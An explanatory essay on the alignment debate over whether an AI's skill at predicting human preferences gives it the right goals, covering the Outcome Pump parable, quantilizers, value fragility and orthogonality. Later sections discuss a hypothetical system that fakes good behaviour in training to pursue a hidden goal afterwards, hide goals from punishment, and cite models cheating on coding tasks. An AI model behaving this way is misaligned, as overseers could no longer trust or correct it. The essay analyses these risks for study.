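# Specifying human preferences versus predicting human responses in AI alignment

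## Beliefs, goals and the question in dispute

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence that acts as people want it to. A system that serves people well has to predict what they would choose, approve of or regret. It also needs the right goals, because a system may know what people want and still work towards something else. Researchers have argued for years over how much skill at predicting people helps with giving an AI the right goals. The argument intensified in 2023, when GPT-4 and other language models were giving sensible answers to ordinary moral questions.

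Suppose a woman is inside a burning building while her daughter watches from the street. A firefighter might lead the woman out by a staircase the fire has not reached, or the gas main might explode and throw her body into the street. Both events get her out of the building. A language model that reads this story can identify which one the daughter would prefer. It can also recognize that rescue with burns is worse than rescue without them but better than death. But we can't infer from these judgments which of the two events the model would bring about if it had the power to do either.

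The story adapts one from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, where the explosion comes from an "Outcome Pump", an imaginary mindless device that makes a specified outcome happen. In a 2024 comment on the essay, Yudkowsky accepts for the sake of argument that language models answer such questions correctly, but denies that this makes it easy to get the same information into the preferences of a very powerful AI.

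Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he and two colleagues developed the argument. MIRI's *Team* page lists Nate Soares as president and Rob Bensinger under communications. Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, and the position's slogan comes from Bensinger's 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Matthew Barnett takes the other side. Fortune reported that he left the research group Epoch AI and joined Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. In his 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he argues that language models have made one part of alignment look easier than MIRI once said it was.

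### The expected-utility picture

Decision theory has a standard way to keep what an agent believes apart from what it wants. The agent considers each action $a$ open to it and picks the one that maximises

$$\sum_x P(x \mid a)\,U(x)$$

Here $x$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P(x \mid a)$ is the probability the agent gives to $x$ if it takes action $a$, and $U(x)$ is a number for how highly the agent ranks $x$. $P$ is the agent's predictive model of what is true and what will happen, including what people will say and do. $U$ represents the agent's preferences and is called its utility function in decision theory.

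Now give two agents the burning building and the same two actions. The probabilities below are invented, and both agents hold them.

| Outcome for the woman | Probability if a firefighter uses the stairs | Probability if the gas main explodes | Utility for agent A | Utility for agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, unhurt | 0.70 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Outside, dead | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |
| Still inside | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

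Agent A's goal is for her to get out unhurt. The stairs score 0.70 and the explosion 0.01, so A sends the firefighter. Agent B's goal is only for her to be outside. The stairs then score 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75 and the explosion 0.01 + 0.98 = 0.99, so B blows up the building.

B's beliefs about fires and families are correct. Like A, it gives the woman a one-in-a-hundred chance of surviving the blast unhurt, and it can forecast the daughter's horror just as well, because that forecast comes from $P$. More knowledge would make B better at finding ways to get bodies out of buildings, but it would not change B's goal.

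Telling the daughter which rescue she would prefer is an action, so $U$ governs it like any other. B will answer honestly if honest answers lead to outcomes B ranks highly, and otherwise it may lie or keep quiet. A correct answer therefore shows that the system has the knowledge, but not why it chose to share it.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the two kinds of work prediction and steering. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book, they base the division on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function. Strictly, the theorem takes the probabilities as given and derives only the utilities; Leonard Savage later derived both. They conclude that two good predictors with the same information tend to agree,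 because predictions can be checked against reality. Goals have no comparable check, so the generals on two sides of a war may be equally skilled and want opposite results.

The picture describes how an AI behaves, not how it is built. Yudkowsky and Soares say that real AIs do not have separate modules for predicting and steering, and that good prediction often requires steering, as when a physicist has to plan an experiment. A trained system also need not pursue any goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for something that would, though the cap itself does no searching.

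In Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critic objects that Yudkowsky and Soares build steering into their definition of intelligence and so assume what they need to prove. The critic notes that Google Maps predicts commute times but cannot drive a car. This is a fair objection to the claim that every highly intelligent system must act on the world, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between $P$ and $U$, which the critic also relies on. The critic and the authors disagree about whether capable predictors will have a $U$ worth worrying about.

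### Three things "specifying values" can mean

Specifying human values means getting information about them into a particular place, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from people not saying which place they mean.

*Epistemic specification* means getting the information into an AI's predictive model. In the burning building example, an AI has it when it can forecast that the daughter will choose the stairs. *Preference specification* means getting the information into the AI's preferences, so that the AI acts to bring about what those values favour. Agent A has this, at least for this one decision, and agent B does not. Both terms are coined for this report, and the first follows Yudkowsky's phrase "the epistemic part of the problem".

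*Value identification* is an older term. Yudkowsky, in *Value identification problem* (2015), defines it as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from non-valuable outcomes". Barnett takes this to mean producing an actual function that people can use, which takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is, about as accurately as an ordinary person would judge. In the example, the function would return agent A's utility for any outcome. It could exist without any AI pursuing those utilities.

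On Barnett's account, value identification is therefore a stronger requirement than epistemic specification, because an AI may understand human values without providing a reliable way to read them off. It is still weaker than preference specification, because a readable function may go unused. His case against MIRI depends on this middle position existing. In his comment, Yudkowsky distinguishes only belief from preference, and a reader who does the same will tend to take Barnett to be saying that GPT-4 understands values and is therefore safe, which he denies saying.

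### Language models, feedback and superintelligence

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Benjamin Todd's *Why AI won't do what we want by default* describes training as feeding data through the network and nudging the parameters to make good outputs more likely, trillions of times over. The data is text, most of it written by people, and the initial task is to predict what comes next. The score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed.

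Yudkowsky and Soares use the colour of the sky to explain why the score uses a logarithm. Suppose the sky is blue eight times in ten and grey otherwise. If the score were simply the probability given to the right answer, a model that always gave blue 100 percent would average 0.8. A model that gave the accurate probabilities, 80 percent blue and 20 percent grey, would average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so this scoring rewards overconfidence. (They print 0.64, which leaves out the last term.) With logarithms, the average is 0.8 log *p* + 0.2 log (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability given to blue. This is highest at *p* = 0.8, so accurate probabilities score best. Training on human writing with this score produces a system that predicts what people would say, before anyone has tried to make it helpful.

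Training on human feedback comes afterwards. In the usual version, people compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Human judgment is therefore both what the reward model predicts and, through its scores, an influence on the language model. If the language model ends up with preferences, nobody has explicitly specified them.

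Hubinger and colleagues supply the usual terms for the two places where such training can go wrong. *Outer alignment* means closing the gap between what the programmers intend and the objective they train on, here the reward model's score. *Inner alignment* means closing the gap between that training objective and the objective the trained system pursues, if it pursues one. They illustrate the inner gap with an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door in a maze. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the trained agent may navigate expertly to the red objects, even though nothing was wrong with the reward.

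Value identification roughly corresponds to outer alignment, and specifying preferences through training seems to require both outer and inner alignment. These terms are used loosely, though. LessWrong's *Outer alignment* entry describes inner alignment as the question of how to aim an AI at any objective at all, which is close to what Soares has long described as most of the problem. Alex Turner rejects the division. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he argues that nobody needs an objective that would be safe for a smart agent to optimise directly, because a training signal shapes a network's internal workings and does not have to be a copy of the goal. If he is right, value identification is an unnecessary step, and neither success nor failure at it is strong evidence about whether alignment is hard.

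"Superintelligence" has no single agreed definition. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes it as a mind much more intelligent than any human. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he means something like a system better at every cognitive task than any human, and probably than all humans combined. Stockfish beats everyone at chess but does not qualify, because its ability is limited to chess. Assuming superintelligence makes epistemic specification seem to require almost no extra work, since such a mind would learn about human beings as it learns about everything else. It also makes errors in $U$ far more harmful, since the system could carry out plans that no one could stop. Present-day language models fit the argument awkwardly because they have much of the relevant knowledge but nothing like the power. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of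 being aligned?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that it even makes sense to speak of "the preferences" of models as they stood in mid-2025.

### What the two sides disagree about

The dispute breaks down into three questions, and a person can side with Yudkowsky on one and with Barnett on another.

In the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky argues that no short wish is safe, because what the daughter wants for her mother depends on much of what she values. He insists that the essay's point is only about how much information a wish must specify, and that it leaves open whether that information would be easy to enter. Barnett does not dispute that values are complex, but he thinks this shows only that an AI has to learn them, since nobody could write them out by hand.

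No one in this exchange thinks a superintelligence would be bad at predicting people. Yudkowsky says that in 2007 he would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes" if asked whether one could match today's language models on the burning building example. Barnett's claim is that people can openly read and check GPT-4's judgments, and he expects that a successor could serve as an adequate "human value function". Neither of them resolves the worry that what people say when asked may differ from what they value, in which case predicting their answers may not be enough to specify their values.

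*Do a system's predictions come to govern its actions?* Barnett says explicitly that he is not arguing that GPT-4 cares about maximising human value, though his critics often suppose he claims more than he does. A commenter replying to Yudkowsky goes further and points out that models trained to follow instructions not only understand them but largely carry them out as intended. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares cite versions of the Claude model that say cheating is wrong when asked but have cheated on programming tasks. Another commenter in the 2024 thread thinks the problem has changed because language models came to understand human values before becoming dangerous. In this view, an AI has to understand human values before it can care about them, and the old fear was that any system able to understand them would already be dangerous. Developers can now use that understanding as a training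 target, but the same commenter adds that a system that cared about human values and one that was deceiving its trainers could both meet that target.

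## How much information a safe wish must contain

In Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, a person in a wheelchair wants to get their mother out of a burning building and owns a device called the Outcome Pump. The pump uses a tiny time machine to reset time until whatever the user has specified happens, always within the laws of physics, and it breaks down if the user asks for something too improbable. It has no mind, so it cannot misunderstand a wish or resent the person making it.

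The Outcome Pump doesn't take requests in English. It has 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photo of their mother's head and shoulders, and the software identifies the rest of her body because it is attached to them. The user then makes a time reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. A gas explosion satisfies this wish very well because it increases that distance so quickly.

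The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Every wish automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses it, which should rule out futures that horrify the user. But the button penalises only reported regret. It goes unpressed if the user is content, and also if the user dies before pressing it, as happens in the story when a flaming beam crushes them.

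An obvious repair is to forbid explosions. The user adds that any future which scatters the building's materials over too large a volume should almost certainly reset. The mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky imagines a wish with more clauses, each of which rules out only one bad outcome. One forbids crumbling walls, because a building without walls has no inside, and another forbids waiting for the fire to burn out so that a rescue worker can remove the body.

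People find these paths hard to foresee because they never consider plans they would rank extremely low. Yudkowsky compares this to the mistake of some early biologists, who predicted that selection for small populations would make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had considered only the solutions they would have used themselves.

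The patches also record what the user rejects without recording why. The user rejects blowing up a building with their mother in it because they foresee that she would die and don't want her to, not because their brain stores a rule against it. A patch against the explosion leaves out this reason, which would also have ruled out the window. Yudkowsky compares this to programming arithmetic by entering sums one at a time, so that the machine can add fifteen and fifteen but needs a separate entry for fifteen plus sixteen.

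Wishing for the mother to be alive and unhurt would be much better, but that wish leaves out her state of mind. A rescue by a giant purple monster would traumatise her, and a wormhole to a desert island would save her life but cut her off from everyone she knows. The rescue might also lead to the death of the family dog, or of a convicted murderer who tries to save her, or to the loss of every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. Most people have views on all these trade-offs, and the user can't tell in advance which will matter. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie that already shared all the user's criteria would be safe, but it wouldn't need to hear the wish.

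The examples make this plausible but don't prove it. Someone could wish for the mother to be alive and well, with nobody else harmed and as little else changed as possible, and that would exclude nearly every disaster in the essay. The weak point is "as little else changed as possible". Some changes matter enormously and others not at all, and specifying which ones matter would require much of the information that the short wish was supposed to leave out.

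### Counting the bits

The essay's claim about size uses algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that produces it is much shorter than the record itself.

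A long list can contain little information. A table of every sum of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, but a program that adds is very short. So the endless patches show only that listing verdicts is a bad way to write down a morality, not that a morality has no compact form. Yudkowsky accepts that some finite message would describe all the judgments a person would make, since a brain is finite, but says that the message need not be short. LessWrong's entry *complexity of value* similarly says that what humans want does not compress easily into a simple function that someone could feed into a computer.

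Nobody has measured the minimum length of a safe wish, and there is no general method for doing so. The length of any working program is an upper bound, but a shorter program might always exist. The minimum also depends on what the program can use, and a wish that could refer to an existing model of human judgment might be far shorter.

In his 2024 comment on the essay, Yudkowsky guesses a few tens of thousands of bits and then uses 13,333 as a stand-in, which is less than two kilobytes, or roughly a page of plain text. He says he only needs the figure to be above a hundred and below a billion, because the problem is about the same anywhere in that range. He doesn't explain why, but the arithmetic suggests a reason. A hundred bits distinguish about 10³⁰ possibilities, too many to hit the right one by luck. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, which is easy to store and send. So someone has to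 put the information into the system's preferences on purpose, but the amount of information is not an obstacle.

Yudkowsky adds that nothing in the essay rules out the work being as easy as having people enter 13,333 yes-or-no answers. That number is the minimum and assumes ideal questions, because an answer carries a full bit only if yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If 95 percent of the moralities still possible imply a yes, the answer carries about 0.29 bit on average.

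People also make mistakes. Suppose each answer is right 90 percent of the time, that errors are independent of one another, and that they are as likely on a true yes as on a true no. Information theory then gives the most that one answer can carry:

$$1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53 \text{ bit}$$

Dividing 13,333 by this gives the minimum number of answers people would have to supply, about 25,100. Getting close to that minimum requires cleverly overlapping questions. A cruder method is to ask 23 people each question and take the majority answer. This takes about 307,000 answers and has a better than 99 percent chance of getting every bit right. If each answer were right only 60 percent of the time, even the theoretical minimum would rise to about 459,000.

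These numbers are manageable for a large organisation. The assumption that errors are independent matters much more, because if most people get a question wrong in the same way, asking more of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### Why an unlikely wish is more dangerous

One commenter on the essay thinks its conclusion is wrong. Ordinary rescues are far more common than explosions that hurl people out of buildings, so a device that only resets time should produce an ordinary rescue unless the wish strongly favours something stranger. On this view, only wishes for improbable things are dangerous.

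The device's mathematics is simple enough to check this. Suppose that without the pump, a future $x$ would happen with probability $P(x)$, and that the pump resets time with probability $r(x)$ whenever $x$ happens. Any single run ends in $x$ and avoids a reset with probability $P(x)(1-r(x))$. Each reset starts again from the same odds, so the final probability is

$$P'(x) = \frac{P(x)\,(1-r(x))}{\sum_y P(y)\,(1-r(y))}$$

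Yudkowsky gives no formula, but his description implies multiplying each outcome's original probability by the probability that it doesn't trigger a reset. In his coin example, the reset probability is 99 percent for heads and 1 percent for tails. Heads gets a relative weight of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 and tails gets 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, which gives his stated odds of 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

His other example is a machine that dispenses money. He gives $10 a reset probability of 99.999999 percent and $100 a reset probability of 99.99999 percent. Only the ratio between the chances of avoiding a reset affects the result, and $100 is ten times as likely as $10 to avoid one. If the machine would normally pay $10 a thousand times as often as $100, it will still pay $10 a hundred times as often. Yudkowsky says such a function tends to get an outcome that is as high as possible, but this is true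 only if, as outcomes get higher, the chance of avoiding a reset rises faster than their normal probability falls.

The commenter's idea comes from a design by Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI. In her abstract, published in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), she describes a system that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantilizer, starts with some ordinary distribution over actions, such as the things people usually do. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so if the quantilizer picks from the top tenth, a disaster becomes at most ten times as likely.

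A wish that sets a threshold works the same way. If the pump always resets futures that fail the condition and never resets the rest, $q$ is the probability that the condition would have been met without the pump. The table below applies the formula to the fire, using invented base rates. The threshold wish is for the mother to be at least 30 metres from the centre of the building within twenty minutes. Under the gentle distance wish, the chance of avoiding a reset is proportional to her distance, and under the steep one, it grows tenfold with every 25 metres.

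| Future | Distance | Base rate | Threshold wish | Gentle distance wish | Steep distance wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued alive | 50 m | 20% | 79.97% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Brought out dead | 50 m | 5% | 19.99% | 15.4% | 0.05% |
| Still inside | 5 m | 74.99% | 0% | 23.0% | 0.01% |
| Thrown clear by an explosion | 200 m | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.12% | 99.7% |

With these numbers, the commenter is right about the threshold wish. A quarter of all futures already meet it, so the pump makes each of those about four times as likely, and the chance of the explosion rises from one in 10,000 to four in 10,000. The gentle distance wish is also fairly harmless. The steep one makes the explosion almost certain, because a million-fold advantage for the extra 150 metres outweighs the rarity of explosions. Threshold wishes can go wrong too: if the user asks for 100 metres instead of 30, only the explosion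 qualifies, so the pump always causes it.

The claim that "no wish is safe" is too strong for a device that samples from ordinary events. The user in the essay asked for something close to the steep wish, but a different wording could have helped. The threshold wish still leaves the mother dead in a fifth of cases, because the user forgot to ask for her to be alive. It turns out reasonably well only because most people who get out of burning buildings get out alive.

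Other commenters reply that the pump samples from physically possible outcomes, not from ordinary events as a person would picture them. Whether a firefighter reaches the mother in time may already be settled when the user presses Enter. If the nearest fire engine is too far away, no small random disturbance will bring it closer. The remaining possibilities are events that a tiny physical change could set off, such as a chain reaction started by a spot of heat. Suppose that, given the exact state of the world, a rescue has a probability of 10⁻¹² and an explosion 10⁻⁹. Then even under the modest threshold wish, an explosion is a thousand times as likely as a rescue.

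The commenters never settle what the pump would do. One thinks it would more easily disturb a firefighter's nerve cells, or corrupt its own sensors, than blow up a gas main. Another points out that in the essay, aliens can arrive by coincidence. This makes little sense if the pump works by small random nudges, since the aliens would have had to set out long before. The original critic concedes that the user's expectations are the wrong distribution, but still expects a rescue unless the mother was practically certain to die.

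One of the critic's allies says that if strange outcomes come from a strange sampling process, the fault lies with the machine and the parable isn't really about wishes. This seems partly right. The bound of $1/q$ holds for any distribution, but it is reassuring only if the distribution is mostly benign. Ordinary rescues are benign because firefighters and neighbours care whether people live. A short wish can be safe when such people supply much of the morality it leaves out. A system that finds plans no human would think of still needs that information, but gets less of it from human habits.

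### Whether small errors destroy everything

A specification can be long and still tolerate mistakes. Someone who gets 13,000 of the 13,333 answers right might end up with a future almost as good as the one they wanted. A safe wish must contain the whole of a human morality only if leaving out or distorting a small part does enormous damage.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". Each of his examples removes a single element. Without boredom, a mind might replay one ideal experience forever. Without any concern for contact with reality, people might spend their lives in machines that simulate achievement and love. Without consciousness, nobody would be there to enjoy any of it.

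The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, looks for a formal argument behind these examples. The closest he finds is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. A slightly wrong utility function may match the true one closely in familiar situations, but an extreme optimiser searches a much larger space, where the two may be only weakly related. The future that scores highest on the wrong function may be worth no more than one picked at random.

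A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a future divides one unit of resources between pleasure and discovery, in amounts $a$ and $b$, and its true value is $\sqrt{ab}$, so a future that lacks either one is worthless. The best division is half and half, with a value of 0.5. Suppose also that a maximiser is given the wrong function, $0.51a + 0.49b$. The two functions nearly agree close to an even division. At $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, the true value is 0.490 and the wrong function gives 0.502. But the wrong function keeps rising slightly as $a$ grows, so the maximiser puts everything into pleasure and the true value drops to zero. If $a$ had been restricted to between 0.4 and 0.6, the maximiser would have chosen 0.6 and lost only 2 percent of the best possible value.

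Carlsmith doesn't think the general argument is conclusive. Its defenders would have to say much more about when and why the two functions diverge.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples involve the wrong kind of error. They show that value does not survive losing a component entirely, which implies little about smaller distortions. By the same standard, she says, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Grace thinks forgetting boredom is a similar mistake, made by a person writing down human values from memory.

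The invented model supports her too. Suppose an AI learns the right kind of function but with slightly wrong weights, and maximises $a^{0.6}b^{0.4}$ instead of $\sqrt{ab}$. It chooses $a = 0.6$ and loses 2 percent, even with no limit on its search. The damage a small error does therefore depends on the kind of error, and we can't work it out by counting how many bits are wrong.

The analogy with faces is incomplete, because a face generator produces typical examples of what it has learned. If researchers instead search for the image that makes a network respond most strongly, without constraining it to look natural, they tend to get noisy patterns that don't look like anything. Likewise, typical samples from a learned model of human values might be fine even if the highest-scoring future is not, and a powerful maximiser would search for that future. The gentle wish and the steep one differed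 in the same way. Grace would answer that real systems need not be maximisers, since perfect utility maximisation is computationally intractable and customers have reasons to avoid systems that come too close to it.

Both writers also point out that people's values differ. Grace argues that human values occupy a region rather than a single point, and that even one person might reach different places in it after reflecting in different ways. An AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, in expectation, than leaving the future to some other human. Carlsmith applies the fragility argument to his friends, some of whom would be content with endless repeated bliss or life in an experience machine. If any small difference in values ruins everything under extreme optimisation, then by Yudkowsky's standards those friends are as bad as an AI that fills the universe with paperclips,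 the field's stock example of a worthless goal. Even a good book or a love affair might change a person's values enough to make them fail by that person's earlier standards.

The hypothesis that humans would converge if they thought for long enough would avoid this problem, but Carlsmith calls it a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has defended. He thinks a great many humans with that much power would do far better than paperclips. If he is right, the outcome can still be good when the values behind it differ at least as much as one person's do from another's. Grace concludes that showing an AI's values to be imperfect isn't enough to predict disaster, because the outcome depends on whether they are close enough, and nobody knows how close they need to be.

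## Why learning to predict people differs from acquiring their goals

Even an AI that could describe human values perfectly might not share them. This was Yudkowsky's central point in his 2023 reply to Barnett. He wrote that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting whether a human would give something a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. He called producing accurate beliefs "theoretically straightforward" and shaping preferences "theoretically hard".

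He compares progress on prediction to better ball-bearings for a perpetual motion machine. If anyone could build such a machine, it might well contain low-friction bearings. But an inventor who halves the friction has no more reason to expect the machine to work, because friction was never the main problem. Similarly, an AI can't pursue human values without representing them somehow, but representing them better doesn't reduce the main difficulty.

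Yudkowsky's comparison to perpetual motion expresses his belief without giving a reason for it. Perpetual motion contradicts the laws of physics, whereas he and Soares say in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that ways to make an AI steer where people want should exist in principle. If an alignment method can work, refining it is ordinary progress, like fitting better bearings to an engine.

The complexity of human values makes it harder to get an AI to adopt them. If a goal took one bit to specify, an unreliable method of shaping goals might succeed by luck. Suppose the goal takes 13,333 bits and the method gets each bit right 999 times in 1,000, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all right is about 1.6 in a million. On average, though, the method would get only about 13 bits wrong, and a small error isn't always ruinous.

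Bensinger explains why the same complexity is much less of an obstacle for beliefs. To teach an AI the state of the world economy, people would give it some basic knowledge and the ability to reason and look for information, rather than a long list of facts to recite. The AI would work out the rest. This shortcut fails if they want the AI to value some complicated state of the economy, because reasoning well about economies doesn't lead to wanting any particular one.

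It is less clear how the distinction applies to an actual language model. One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without holding them, since training a network to predict doesn't show what happens inside it. Another answered that calling such models predictors only describes their output, which is a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If that is all the label means, a model could be a predictor and still contain something that works like a preference.

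### Hume's gap and the orthogonality thesis

In 2024 Yudkowsky placed the division in roughly the same spot as "Hume's Guillotine", the gap between what is and what ought to be. The philosopher David Hume noticed that moral writers would describe God or human affairs and then suddenly start saying what people ought to do, a change he thought facts alone could not justify. Someone who sees the sun shining can infer that it is warm outside, but to conclude that they ought to go out, they also need to assume something like "being warm is better than being cold".

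Yudkowsky says in *Orthogonality Thesis* that he needs only the weaker claim that an agent can answer factual questions without first deciding which outcomes are better. Questions about what humans approve of are factual. "Most people would say the firefighter ought to use the stairs" contains an "ought", but it describes what people would say, so an AI can learn it from evidence, as it can learn the temperature outside.

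He takes the idea further with a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible. The machine only has to answer factual questions, such as how many paperclips a given plan would produce. The value of human life plays no part in its calculations, so if it dismantles a person for raw material, it isn't because it disagrees with anyone about that value.

Hume's is-ought gap is about logical inference, so someone could accept it and still think that understanding morality would motivate any intelligent being. Hume also held that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, which would rule this out. Bostrom (2012) doesn't rely on that view in *The Superintelligent Will* when he defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). He argues that even if some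 moral beliefs motivate by themselves, an AI might have a stronger desire, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

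*Orthogonality*, an entry in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the main argument for the thesis. Someone who had to sell titanium cubes to feed a family could work out how to make many of them, and would keep going after realising that cubes are boring. Another mind could use the same calculations to choose its actions directly, without wanting money or anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such an AI could "ace a written exam on ethics" and still pursue only cubes.

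A commenter in the 2023 discussion suspects that the values people hold strongly have some kind of proof behind them, which other agents might eventually find. Bensinger answers that he likes vanilla ice cream but doesn't infer that every advanced alien species will like it too. To him, human values look like an accident of how particular populations evolved. The commenter replies that aliens with similar bodies, from similar planets, probably would like ice cream. That may be true, but then the shared taste depends on biology, not intelligence.

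The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that minds with strange goals are possible. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares all say that it leaves open how hard any particular goal would be to instil. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises people for defending this modest claim and then arguing as if it made alignment extremely unlikely. Bostrom guessed in 2012 that a goal such as counting the grains of sand on an island would be easier to create than a human-like set of values. Yudkowsky and Soares now think that training most easily instils complex, weird and unintended goals. Both guesses need support from an account of how training works.

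### How reality "bites back"

Bensinger argued in the 2023 discussion that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. A flaw in reasoning that keeps an AI from understanding human psychology will probably also hurt its work in astrophysics, biochemistry and economics, so training on any of these subjects can help remove the flaw, even if nobody knows it exists. But an AI that cares less about human welfare need not be worse at predicting stars or prices. Training it to predict them therefore won't make it care more, so developers have to target its preferences directly.

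Yudkowsky made much the same argument a year earlier in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. His narrower version concerns goals that fit the training objective on one range of test cases but depart from it on a wider range. He concludes that once an AI's capabilities start to generalise far beyond its training, its alignment won't generalise as far.

The commenter 1a3orn objects that Bensinger's contrast depends on what developers choose to train. Training changes a model to reduce its errors, as scored by a formula called the loss function. Developers could devote half of both the training and test examples to doing the right thing, and the AI would then be corrected as much for learning the wrong preferences as for learning false facts.

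In reply, Bensinger imagines developers who want a smarter-than-human AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. He accepts that current techniques can push an AI towards this goal to some extent, but gives three reasons why the push is weaker than it looks.

### Good behaviour from another goal

Suppose the AI's real goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible, and it believes that maximising diamond will serve this goal, perhaps because it has inferred that its programmer wants diamonds. It then behaves just like an AI that wants diamonds, so training does not select against its real goal. The table compares it with three other imaginary systems being trained to make diamonds.

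| Final goal | Relevant belief | Behaviour in training | Score | Behaviour once approval no longer matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Correct chemistry | Makes diamonds | High | Makes diamonds |
| Diamonds | Mistakes graphite for diamond | Makes graphite | Low | Makes graphite |
| Digits of π | Sees no use for diamonds | Calculates π | Low | Calculates π |
| Digits of π | Making diamonds now will allow more π later | Makes diamonds | High | Calculates π |

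1a3orn is right about the system that openly calculates π. Its low score gives training an error to correct, as does the low score of the system that makes graphite. Beliefs and goals therefore differ less sharply than the slogan suggests, since training can act on an error in either if the error shows up in scored behaviour. But the objection doesn't apply to the system that makes diamonds in order to calculate π. More training examples won't expose it if it makes diamonds in all of them.

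Another commenter says that agents with wrong goals suffer consequences in the world. An animal that feels no pain will burn itself badly on a hot stove, and other agents may destroy or modify an agent whose goals offend them. This is true of goals that others can detect, but a system that foresees the punishment has a reason to hide its goal. The threat could therefore encourage the behaviour that Bensinger describes. Bensinger also points out that developers can't give an AI a thumbs-down for destroying the world, because they would be dead.

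Still, the example shows only that training might fail to remove such a system; it doesn't show that training would produce one. For that to happen, the AI would need to develop a lasting goal and some understanding of its situation before training had given it the goal its developers intended. Two systems that score equally well also aren't necessarily equally likely to emerge from training. One reader of the 2025 book argues that the design of neural networks favours simple functions, so training doesn't pick at random among everything that passes the test. That could favour either an honest system or a strategic one, depending on which is simpler for a network to represent.

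One of 1a3orn's guesses about how a pessimist would respond was that training on good conduct works for today's relatively stupid systems, but that people will no longer be able to give useful feedback once an AI can revise its own beliefs in complex ways. 1a3orn couldn't supply a reason for this and wrote question marks instead. One possible reason is that the AI might behave strategically, so people giving feedback on what it does could no longer tell why it does it.

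### Whether goals improve together

Bensinger's next reason is that capabilities tend to improve together. Training that makes an AI better at some Atari games usually makes it better at others, but doesn't make it care more about diamonds. The MIRI list attributes this to a relatively simple structure that underlies all successful reasoning, and claims that nothing comparable underlies alignment.

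1a3orn thinks it is a mistake to discuss what an AI will tend towards without saying how people train it. In 1a3orn's view, developers control all the gradients, the calculated changes by which training adjusts a network. An AI acquires wants only from the behaviour that developers reinforce, and they can make that reinforcement as sensitive to human morality as they like. 1a3orn expects learning not to hurl coffee at the person who asked for it to be much the same as learning not to kill everyone when asked for a cure for cancer.

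This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence produces its own goals regardless of training. But it overstates the designers' control, because they can choose every adjustment to the network without choosing what it learns from them. In the maze with the red doors, the designers reward exactly what they want and may still get an agent that seeks red objects.

The comparison between the coffee and the cancer cure is more promising, because both kinds of restraint could come from a single habit of acting only in ways the asker would accept. If networks readily learn that habit in a general form, good goals have something like the common core that Yudkowsky denies. Researchers can test this by training a model on one trait and checking whether its other traits also change.

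### Half of human values

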